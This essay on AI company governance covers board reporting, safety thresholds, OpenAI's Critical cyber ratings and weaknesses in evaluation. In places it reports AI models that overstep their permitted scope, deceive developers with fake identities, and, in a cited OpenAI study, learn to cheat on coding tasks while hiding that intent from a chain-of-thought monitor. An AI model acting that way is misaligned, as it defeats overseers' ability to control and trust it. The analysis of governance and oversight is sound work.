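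Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust can choose directors who care about safety, but those directors still need good information. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to share a decision to proceed with a model, and the capability report behind it, with the board and the Trust before going ahead, but they did not need approval from either.

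### Committees under a controlling shareholder

As of early December 2026, Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have named their committees. At Google's parent, Alphabet, the work may fit the board committee for regulatory risk and compliance that the company agreed to create in 2025 to settle a shareholder lawsuit over antitrust violations.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60.6% of the votes, so the members of an independent committee would depend on his votes for their seats. According to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026), another special committee proposed ending his extra voting rights if, for example, he left the company, but he indicated that he would not support any change that could take away his control.

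SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, has a similar problem. Two of its directors are negotiating a possible merger with Tesla because they have no financial interest in the deal. But both have long-standing ties to Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, according to Minval Politika's *SpaceX и Tesla*, which retells a *Financial Times* report. Another director whom SpaceX counted as independent, Donald Harrison, works for Alphabet, whose AI models compete with xAI's. He resigned in November, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX director resigns from board one day after US elections*. Directors who are formally independent can still find it hard to tell the founder to delay a model.

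### The duty to have a reporting system

Many American companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors have a legal duty to obtain information about serious risks. Delaware courts developed this duty in lawsuits that shareholders brought against directors on a company's behalf. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, about a health-care company accused of paying doctors for referrals, the court wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure a reporting system exists. They can breach the duty by setting up no system, or by setting one up and consciously ignoring its warnings.

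*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened this duty. Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream, and in 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to tell it about such problems. The directors argued that the company followed food regulations and that managers briefed them on operations. Delaware's Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed because directors must make their own effort to monitor a risk so central to the business.

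In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that managers raised the subject only when they chose to. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. In both cases the judges decided only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, not whether the allegations were true.

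Preventing catastrophic misuse is plausibly as central to a frontier AI developer as clean factories are to an ice cream maker, but courts don't appear to have ruled on this yet. Delaware judges have been more willing to blame directors for ignoring breaches of the law than for misjudging a business risk. In 2022, for example, a judge dismissed a lawsuit over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, noting that the shareholders had not alleged that the company broke a specific law. California's Senate Bill 53 could therefore make a large difference, because a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework now breaks the law and faces penalties.

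The duty applies to the directors of Anthropic and OpenAI Group, which are both Delaware corporations. Alphabet and Meta also gave Delaware as their state of incorporation in their 2025 annual reports, but AI is only one part of each business, so a court might find it harder to decide which AI risks are central. SpaceX is a Texas company. Texas allows a listed company to set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its shares, that shareholders must own before they can sue on its behalf. A 3% minimum would rule out nearly all shareholders. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba are incorporated outside the United States.

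Even where the duty applies, it protects the company more than the public. Any damages go to the company. Most of these lawsuits fail because shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith. A board with a safety committee, a quarterly report and proper minutes would probably meet the legal standard even if the report contained the wrong measures.

### What BP's board didn't see

BP's board received safety reports before the disaster at the company's Texas City refinery. On 23 March 2005, operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, partly because a faulty gauge showed the level falling while it was rising. The liquid escaped and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people. BP then commissioned an independent panel, led by the former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries.

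The Baker panel reported in 2007 that BP had paid close attention to personal injuries, such as those from falls and vehicle accidents, and had mistaken a decline in them for evidence that its process safety was acceptable. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. A refinery can reduce falls by installing handrails while its pressure valves corrode. The board had relied on information from management, and the panel found that the safety systems worked much less well than the company thought.

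Refusal and hallucination scores are an AI developer's nearest equivalent of BP's injury figures. They are plentiful and often improve from one model to the next, but a board that saw only these scores would have had no warning of the July attack on Hugging Face.

### Seven measures

No study appears to have tested which measures work best for an AI company's board. The case for the following seven measures rests on legal requirements, accidents in other industries, and failures at AI companies.

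A board should see how close the company's models are to each capability threshold, because safeguards take time to build. The report should also estimate when the next model will cross the threshold, and note if the tests are too saturated to tell. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework still didn't specify safeguards for a Critical model, although OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. Directors who had watched the models approach the threshold could have asked for those safeguards months earlier.

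The board needs to see the state of the matching safeguard beside each distance. This follows from Campos and colleagues' method, which pairs every key risk indicator with a key control indicator. Directors should see the required level, the latest result, who ran the test, and whether the test covered the version that customers use. The last detail is easy to overlook, and in the case of GPT-5.5, AISI could not properly test the final safeguards.

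Exceptions and shortened tests belong on the list because a company can keep a strict rule and still waive it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA managers had formally restricted launches because of damage to the rocket seals, then waived the restriction for one flight after another. A presidential commission later found that no system had required them to report these waivers to top management. OpenAI's staff made comparable decisions last summer. They advised that the June alert before the Hugging Face attack was no reason to stop the evaluation. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, according to Not For Private Gain. Each decision may have seemed reasonable to the people who made it, but a director who saw both on one page might have asked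 why the tests were still running.

The board also needs a count of incidents by severity, with the time it took to detect and stop each one. The most serious incidents can't wait for a quarterly report, so the committee should set a severity level at which staff must call its chair the same day. Without such a rule, managers decide what is urgent, as they allegedly did at Blue Bell and Boeing.

Boards should see open audit findings and their age because the Baker panel found that BP sometimes failed to fix problems that its own audits and inspections had identified. An average age can mislead, since a company that quickly closes 30 trivial findings but leaves one serious finding open for a year will still have a low average. The board should see the number of serious findings still open and the age of the oldest.

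Staff dissent is the only item that California already requires large developers to report to their directors. Under Senate Bill 53, a large developer must give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This requirement does not apply to an officer or director whom an employee accuses of wrongdoing. The board should also hear about disagreements that never become formal complaints, such as a safety team's objection that a release committee overruled. A quarter without complaints could mean that staff are content, or that they are afraid to speak or see no point in it.

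Finally, the board should see how much of the company's AI research is done by AI systems and who checks that work. As agents take over research, fewer people may be able to warn the board. The trend in the share of AI-led work and the results of a few comprehension audits would be enough to start a discussion, so directors don't need all 14 of Chan and colleagues' metrics on automation.

This list leaves out most of what public dashboards show, including average scores on harmful requests and grades from outside indices. Staff need the scores to improve the models, and the grades may interest investors. But these measures would rarely change a board's decisions.

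### A one-page report

The table shows what a hypothetical developer's board might receive about one risk, cyberattacks, and about the company as a whole. A model reaches the threshold when it can take control of 80% of simulated networks, and at that point the safeguards must stop 90% of misuse attempts.

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | Supplied by | Decision for the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
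| Networks taken over (threshold 80%) | 55% | 70% | Outside tester | Whether to delay the next model |
| Misuse attempts stopped (90% needed at threshold) | 78% | 81% | Outside tester | Whether to move staff and money to safeguards |
| Exceptions granted; tests cut short | 2; 0 | 5; 2 | Internal audit | Whether to order the tests again, and who may grant exceptions |
| Serious incidents; slowest detection | 1; 2 days | 3; 41 days | Internal audit | Whether to commission an outside investigation |
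| Serious audit findings open; oldest | 6; 95 days | 4; 185 days | External auditor | The date on which work stops if the oldest finding remains open |
| Safety concerns from staff; unresolved | 9; 1 | 4; 3 | Reporting channel | Whether to hear the staff without their managers |
| Research led by AI; audited teams that understood it | 30%; 9 of 10 | 45%; 7 of 10 | Management; auditors | Whether to limit what agents may do without review |

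*All figures are invented.*

The first two lines matter most when the board reads them together. At the current pace, the next model will reach the threshold in about two months, but the safeguards will take nine months to reach 90%. The company would then have to hold the model back for about seven months or break its own rule. Directors who know this now can move engineers to the safeguards or slow the training. If they find out in the week before launch, with customers waiting, they will face far more pressure to grant an exception.

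Two of the apparent improvements may be misleading. The number of serious audit findings fell from six to four, but the oldest has now been open for 185 days, up from 95 last quarter, so the company has been closing other findings and leaving the hardest. Staff raised fewer concerns, but three of the four are unresolved. The company may have fewer problems, or employees may have noticed that complaining achieved little, and the directors can find out which only by talking to them.

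The fall from nine of ten audited teams to seven is weak evidence by itself because the sample is small, but it would still justify auditing more teams before the company hands over more work to AI.

### When management chooses what the board sees

Even a good list of measures is of little use to a board if management controls every figure on it. Helen Toner, an OpenAI board member who voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, claimed in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, responded that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and concluded that concerns about product safety or security were not the reason for it.

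Managers can mislead a board without lying to it. If bad news has to pass through four levels of management, and managers at each level hold back one problem in five because it seems too minor or uncertain, only about 41% of the problems will reach the board. Since a 2023 case about McDonald's, officers of Delaware companies have had their own duty to report serious warning signs upwards, but this doesn't help if a manager fails to recognise a sign as serious.

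OpenAI's committee was designed with some protection against this. In 2024 the company said that, besides briefings from senior management on major releases, the committee would get regular technical reports, monitoring reports after release and contact with the safety and security teams. The contact with staff is especially valuable if the committee chooses whom to meet. It isn't clear how well these arrangements worked. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether, before the attack on Hugging Face, anyone had told the committee about OpenAI's earlier containment failures.

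One remedy is an internal audit team, which checks the work of other departments. The profession's global standards say that the head of internal audit should report directly to the board, and that the board should approve that person's appointment, dismissal and budget. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Jonas Schuett argues that such a team would give an AI company's board a more accurate view of the company's risks, but warns that senior management could gain undue influence over it. The internal team in the White House Accord could do this work, but only if its head can report bad news without risking their job.

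Nvidia's new committee on national security and export controls is an example of such reporting lines, with two staff teams reporting to it directly. It meets at least quarterly, including sessions without management, and hires its own outside experts, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Suzanne Nora Johnson?* (2026). The committee covers chip exports and trade risks, not the safety of AI models, but a safety committee could copy its design.

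The board should also hire the external auditor. US law makes the audit committee of a listed company directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing its financial auditor, because an auditor who depends on managers for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient with them. The White House Accord does not specify who hires the AI auditor. Outside assessors who work inside a company, such as METR's team at Anthropic, could also brief the directors.

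In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission required Facebook (now Meta), which has a controlling shareholder, to set up an independent privacy committee. Only a supermajority of the board could remove the committee's members, and an outside assessor had to report directly to the committee. Meta could voluntarily give its AI safety committee the same protection.

Directors also need the right to see raw evidence, such as incident logs, test transcripts and the full text of an audit. They don't need to read much of it. Suppose management's summaries seriously misdescribe one incident in ten. A committee that picked five incidents at random each quarter and compared the logs with the summaries would have a 41% chance of catching an error in the first quarter and an 88% chance within a year. Random checks also give managers a reason to describe every incident accurately, because they don't know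 which ones directors will check.

### Overload, expertise and legal risk

Directors meet only a few times a year and must also cover finance, hiring and strategy. A company that tracks four risks with two thresholds each would have to report eight distances to thresholds and eight safeguards, in addition to any incidents. Managers can also bury a problem by reporting everything. The page could show only the nearest threshold for each risk and leave the others to an appendix. However, a short list may miss a danger that nobody anticipated. The committee can partly make up for this by asking the head of safety at every meeting what worries them most that isn't on the page.

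Limited expertise is a harder problem. A former banker may not know whether taking over 70% of simulated networks is alarming, or whether the networks resemble real ones. OpenAI's committee is unusual in having two AI researchers, and even they have ties to the industry, since Kolter co-founded Gray Swan and Christiano used to work at OpenAI. People who know frontier AI well enough to challenge its developers have often worked for one. A committee could hire a few technical staff of its own, who would also have time to read the evidence between meetings. In the meantime, directors without technical training can ask when a safeguard will be ready, who tested it and why staff cut a test short.

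A written record of a warning and a sensible response is usually good evidence that directors acted in good faith, even if the response turns out to be wrong. Company lawyers may still object that written warnings create legal risk, and a company might therefore prefer to brief its board orally or in vague terms. Shareholders in a Delaware company can often obtain minutes and board papers before they sue, and a page showing that a serious incident went unnoticed for 41 days would help their case if the directors had done nothing about it. But in *Marchand*, the minutes hurt the directors because they showed no regular discussion of food safety.

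The reasons directors record for a decision can create a different legal risk. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust lawsuits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development. A board is in a much safer legal position if it delays a model because the safeguards stop only 81% of misuse attempts than if it does so because a competitor has agreed to delay too. The minutes should therefore record which measure led to each decision.

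## What happens when an indicator crosses its threshold?

When an indicator crosses its threshold at a US nuclear plant, an outside regulator takes steps it set out in advance. An AI company decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold, what to do and when to resume work. OpenAI delayed one model and shelved another in 2026 after worrying test results, so indicators can change what a company does. But companies have made their written commitments more conditional, and Anthropic has dropped its unconditional pledge to pause.

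### Three emergency shutdowns at one reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) colours each of its performance indicators green, white, yellow or red, using figures that power companies report every quarter. One indicator is the rate of unplanned scrams, which are sudden shutdowns of a reactor by its operators or its automatic systems. The NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone* defines this rate as the number of scrams in the previous four quarters for every 7,000 hours the reactor ran, about a year's operation for a typical plant.

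| Colour | Scrams per 7,000 hours | Meaning for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 3.0 or fewer | No additional oversight |
| White | More than 3.0 | The NRC may increase its oversight |
| Yellow | More than 6.0 | The NRC takes specific required actions |
| Red | More than 25.0 | An unacceptable loss of safety margin |

A reactor with three scrams in 7,000 hours has a rate of exactly 3.0 per 7,000 hours and stays green, but the same number in 6,000 hours would raise the rate to 3.5, which is white. Something similar happened at the Callaway plant in Missouri, which had three unplanned scrams in the last nine months of 2020 and ran for fewer hours than normal. GlobalSpec reported that the NRC told the plant's owner early in 2021 that it had moved Callaway into a category with closer oversight.

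A white indicator leads to an extra inspection. The company first has to find the root cause, and the inspectors must then test its analysis, not just confirm that one was done. The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026) tells them to check how long the problem existed, whether staff missed earlier chances to catch it, and whether the same fault could affect other equipment. They also check that the company's remedies address the root cause and that the company has a way to measure whether those remedies work.

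The company can't avoid the inspection by waiting for the rate to fall. If the indicator returns to green before the inspection is complete, the NRC issues a finding of the same seriousness, which keeps the plant under closer oversight until the inspection is done. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out the response to each level of performance in a table called the Action Matrix, up to an order to shut the plant down. NRC staff need approval from the agency's executive director for operations to depart from the table, and the director must tell the commissioners about every exception.

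Only some of the NRC's boundaries are based on risk. The NRC set the boundary between green and white at a level that 95% of reactors had been doing better than, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, so a white result means that a reactor is unusual, not that it has reached a known level of danger. The higher boundaries are mostly based on risk, and some indicators have none because the NRC could not tie them directly to risk data.

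A rough boundary is good enough for the first step because an unnecessary inspection does little harm. Crossing an AI company's threshold has more expensive consequences, such as holding back a model worth billions of dollars. The company therefore has a much stronger reason to argue that its model hasn't reached the threshold, and it also makes that judgement itself.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

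On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The indicator was the model's hacking ability, which OpenAI judged from internal tests and expert assessments, but the announcement gave no scores.

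OpenAI published more evidence on 1 September, when it decided that Astra had reached the level. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

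OpenAI wrote this threshold in April 2025, more than a year before Astra reached it. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. These conditions contain no numbers, so people could disagree about how many systems count as "many". Still, the experts' results fit the description well, and OpenAI did not reword the threshold to keep Astra below it.

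OpenAI had not written down in the same detail what it would have to do next. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, said it was very unclear what level of assurance would be enough, even for the lower level, High. OpenAI worked out many of the new security requirements only in the weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was therefore setting the conditions for resuming work while that work was on hold and customers were waiting.

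Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) points out that OpenAI's rules also call for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of the new security requirements. On 28 August it restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced that the current version was Critical. OpenAI could argue that its new requirements were the specified safeguards, but nobody outside the company had the authority to decide whether they were.

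The best-known part of the slowdown was OpenAI's two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, which was prompted by the Hugging Face attack rather than the threshold. Astra played no part in that attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay to Astra may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. That is probably right, but the attack and the test results came within weeks of each other, so it's hard to know how much OpenAI would have paused for the test results alone.

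Under the framework, OpenAI's senior management makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group advises management, using one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The announcements about Astra do not name anyone who made these decisions or mention any disagreement.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September and initially limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The company judged its safeguards sufficient, partly because Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on filters and monitoring to catch disallowed requests that the model doesn't refuse.

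Outsiders can check some of this. Users can see that the public model refuses advanced hacking requests, and AISI's tests independently confirmed that Astra is very good at breaking into simulated networks. The owners of the software in which Astra found unknown flaws will be able to confirm that the flaws exist. But outsiders can't check which work OpenAI paused, whether all of it met the new requirements when it resumed, or what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

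By 27 October, eight weeks after OpenAI first rated a model Critical, it had released GPT-6.1 Terra at the same level. Terra costs only $1 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) and has the protections OpenAI built for Astra. In November OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also became OpenAI's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement. The framework is meant to allow repeated Critical releases, because a company that has built adequate safeguards can use them again. But OpenAI has no level above Critical, so the cyber rating can no longer be used to show that a new model needs stronger safeguards than the last.

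### GPT-6.1 Astra stays on the shelf

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). These indicators measured the model's behaviour, not its ability to do harm.

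Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name. It sometimes kept working on a task without asking for permission and used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It had also become less prone to "model laziness", or giving up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent that tries harder will probably run into more limits, so a developer that measured only completed tasks could have mistaken GPT-6.1 Astra for a clear improvement.

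OpenAI had a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that could stop a model before employees used it, but no public document gives a score for scope or honesty at which the company would withhold a release. The public also doesn't know who made the final decision or how far short the model fell. OpenAI publishes system cards for models it releases, so outsiders have much less evidence about a cancelled model.

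The closest outside evidence is about GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that OpenAI did release. In AISI's simulated tests for unsanctioned attacks, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI had good reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra if it was worse than this at staying within scope, but AISI's results can't show that it was.

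The decision is still fairly good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests influence what it releases. The news came just before the company's annual developer conference, an awkward time to lose a flagship product. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), so customers got a new version a few weeks later than planned.

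OpenAI released the model that crossed a published threshold to customers and cancelled the one that had crossed none. These decisions are compatible because the Critical threshold requires stronger safeguards but does not ban release. Still, someone who followed only OpenAI's published ratings would not have predicted which model it would withhold. OpenAI could make decisions like the cancellation easier to check by publishing its tests for scope and honesty, along with the worst result it would accept.

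### Pledges with exceptions

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. Version 3.0 removed that unconditional promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops development alone would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models and let the least careful developers set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

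OpenAI had added its own exception in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind recommends its security levels to the whole industry, arguing that they protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

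The companies are right that one developer's pause does not remove a danger that a rival's model already poses. However, when one company uses its exception, it can give another a reason to do the same. Suppose two companies each allow themselves to match the other's safeguards. If one misjudges a model and releases it with weak safeguards, the other may lower its own, and the first can then cite that as a reason not to restore its original safeguards. Both would end up with lower standards than either wanted. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's would slow this process, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met the condition.

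Critics also worry about losing a clear point at which somebody has to act. Chris Painter of METR told Time that without fixed thresholds to halt development, the danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. This is a strong objection to replacing a rule with case-by-case judgement, since each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last. But a fixed threshold is much less useful if a company will abandon it under pressure, and in that case a conditional promise that the company will keep may protect people better.

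Events in August 2026 gave some support to both sides. OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI still released Astra within weeks, so a company can pause alone. But a two-week pause is little evidence of whether a company could sustain a year-long one, which worries Anthropic more.

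Since then, both companies have held back some of their work. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them reached the internet in September, according to the Chinese news site ITHome (2026). Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026). Companies without a binding pledge do sometimes stop, but outsiders cannot predict when or for how long.

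OpenAI now wants to replace such decisions with thresholds that all developers share. Under the proposal, InfoCom reports, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed each threshold. OpenAI complains that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage when it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Shared thresholds would address this problem, but the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what role governments might play.

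California's Senate Bill 53 already gives published frameworks some legal force, but a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that could be punished for ignoring its threshold can therefore avoid the penalty by changing the threshold first. In the American nuclear industry, by contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the limit on scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns), so a power company cannot raise it after a bad year.

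### When a measure becomes a target

A binding threshold gives people a reason to improve the measure without reducing the danger. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

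The scram indicator shows how this could happen. Scrams are a useful warning because they often follow equipment failures and mistakes. A plant could lower its scram rate through better maintenance, but the rate would also fall if operators hesitated to shut down a reactor by hand when they should, which would make the plant more dangerous. The NRC's inspectors reduce this risk because the regulator doesn't have to rely on the rate alone.

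Targets on some AI safety benchmarks are especially easy to meet because scores rise as models become more capable, even if developers do nothing extra for safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, tested how common this was. The paper gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on its results on general benchmarks, then measured how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Some correlated very closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Others, such as tests of resistance to jailbreaks, correlated much less.

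Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when a developer presents ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. A developer could do this just by publishing the scores of a bigger model, without training on the test or reporting a false number. A benchmark whose scores rise with capability can still be useful, since people benefit if a more capable model gives fewer false answers. But a threshold on such a benchmark would do little to make a developer invest in safety, because its next model would probably pass anyway. On benchmarks of dangerous knowledge, by contrast, more capable models posed a greater hazard.

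Ren and colleagues introduced a newer test, MASK, in 2025 to distinguish a model that lies from one that doesn't know the answer. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so MASK is harder to pass through scale alone. But a better measure does not stop a company from exceeding its own limit and later dropping it, as xAI did with MASK.

In 2025, Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI documented a clear case of Goodhart's law. A model they were training on coding tasks sometimes cheated, and wrote in its chain of thought that it intended to. A second model, used as a monitor, was good at catching this. When the researchers penalised the first model for thoughts the monitor flagged, it cheated somewhat less at first. With more training, it learned to cheat without revealing its intention, and the monitor missed much of the cheating. An indicator based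 on flagged thoughts would have improved while the model continued to cheat.

The experiment took place in training, where a model gets immediate feedback on a huge number of attempts. A company responds to a published threshold much more slowly. No study appears to have shown that such a threshold became less informative because a company aimed at it, though there is good reason to expect this. OpenAI knew which evaluations GPT-6.1 Astra had failed while it was preparing GPT-6.2 Astra. Better results on those evaluations would be good news if its engineers had found and fixed the cause of the earlier model overstepping its scope, but they would be weaker evidence if the engineers had trained the new model on similar exercises until it passed. An outside tester could help distinguish these cases by giving both models tests that OpenAI had not seen, but would need access to the model that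 OpenAI never released.

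## Why are there no agreed evaluation criteria?

AI developers have no agreed evaluation criteria mainly because nobody yet knows how to measure many of the dangers well. Companies also worry about different kinds of harm, keep much of their evidence secret, and have a lot of power over outside evaluators. Most of the relevant laws require developers to explain their tests and thresholds but let them choose both. Several groups have proposed standards, but none of the published ones sets a score at which a model would be too dangerous to release.

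Two developers could each truthfully announce that their new model had passed a hacking evaluation after running very different tests. The first might give outside experts a month with a version that had no safeguards, and fail the model if it broke into a single network. The second might run a public test over a weekend with the safeguards on, and accept any score below 50%. A dashboard with a green mark beside each model would hide the information readers need to compare them. Each developer would have been free to decide whether to test for hacking at all, how hard to push the model, what counted as a pass and how much to publish.

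### 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test

Two results from the same test may not be comparable, because a result can depend heavily on the test set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a clear public example, though it isn't a safety test. It is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. Its score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people.

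ARC Prize, which created the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on the day the model launched in September 2026. Each set used a different harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

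| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The best result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

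Both set-ups are defensible. The Standard harness is better for comparisons because it gives every company's model the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is closer to how customers use the model. OpenAI had made this point about an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On the public version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

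Many people repeated the figures without describing the set-up, comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage did this. The fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result with clear labels.

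A developer that wants to advertise a capable model has a reason to use the harness that gives the highest score. On a test of dangerous abilities, it has a reason to use the one that gives the lowest, because a low score can save it the expense of safeguards. If ARC-AGI-3 had been a hacking test with a threshold of 80%, Astra would have scored below the threshold with one harness and well above it with the other.

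### Measurement is still immature

Outside evaluators and AI companies told NPR that evaluation science is far from good enough to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, said it was hard to say at any given time whether a model's evaluations were sufficient. That depends on how powerful the model is, what people use it for and who can access it. Dan Selsam of OpenAI has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

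Evidence from evaluations can inform a decision about a model without being precise enough to support a pass mark for the whole industry. For example, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

Without agreed criteria, scores can also change after a developer publishes them. The Next Web, citing *Fortune*, reports that OpenAI changed five metrics in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra after publishing it. The model's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because the new figure came from a level of reasoning effort that customers couldn't buy. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the harness and the run.

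When a model's score varies by a few points between runs, a company can choose to publish the result that suits it. In a hypothetical example where the score varies randomly with a standard deviation of three points, a company that ran the test five times and published only the best result would overstate the model's average by about 3.5 points. A company that wanted its model to look less dangerous could publish the lowest result and understate the average by as much. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thinks revisions just before a launch are normal, and suggests that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published score.

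### Different dangers need different tests

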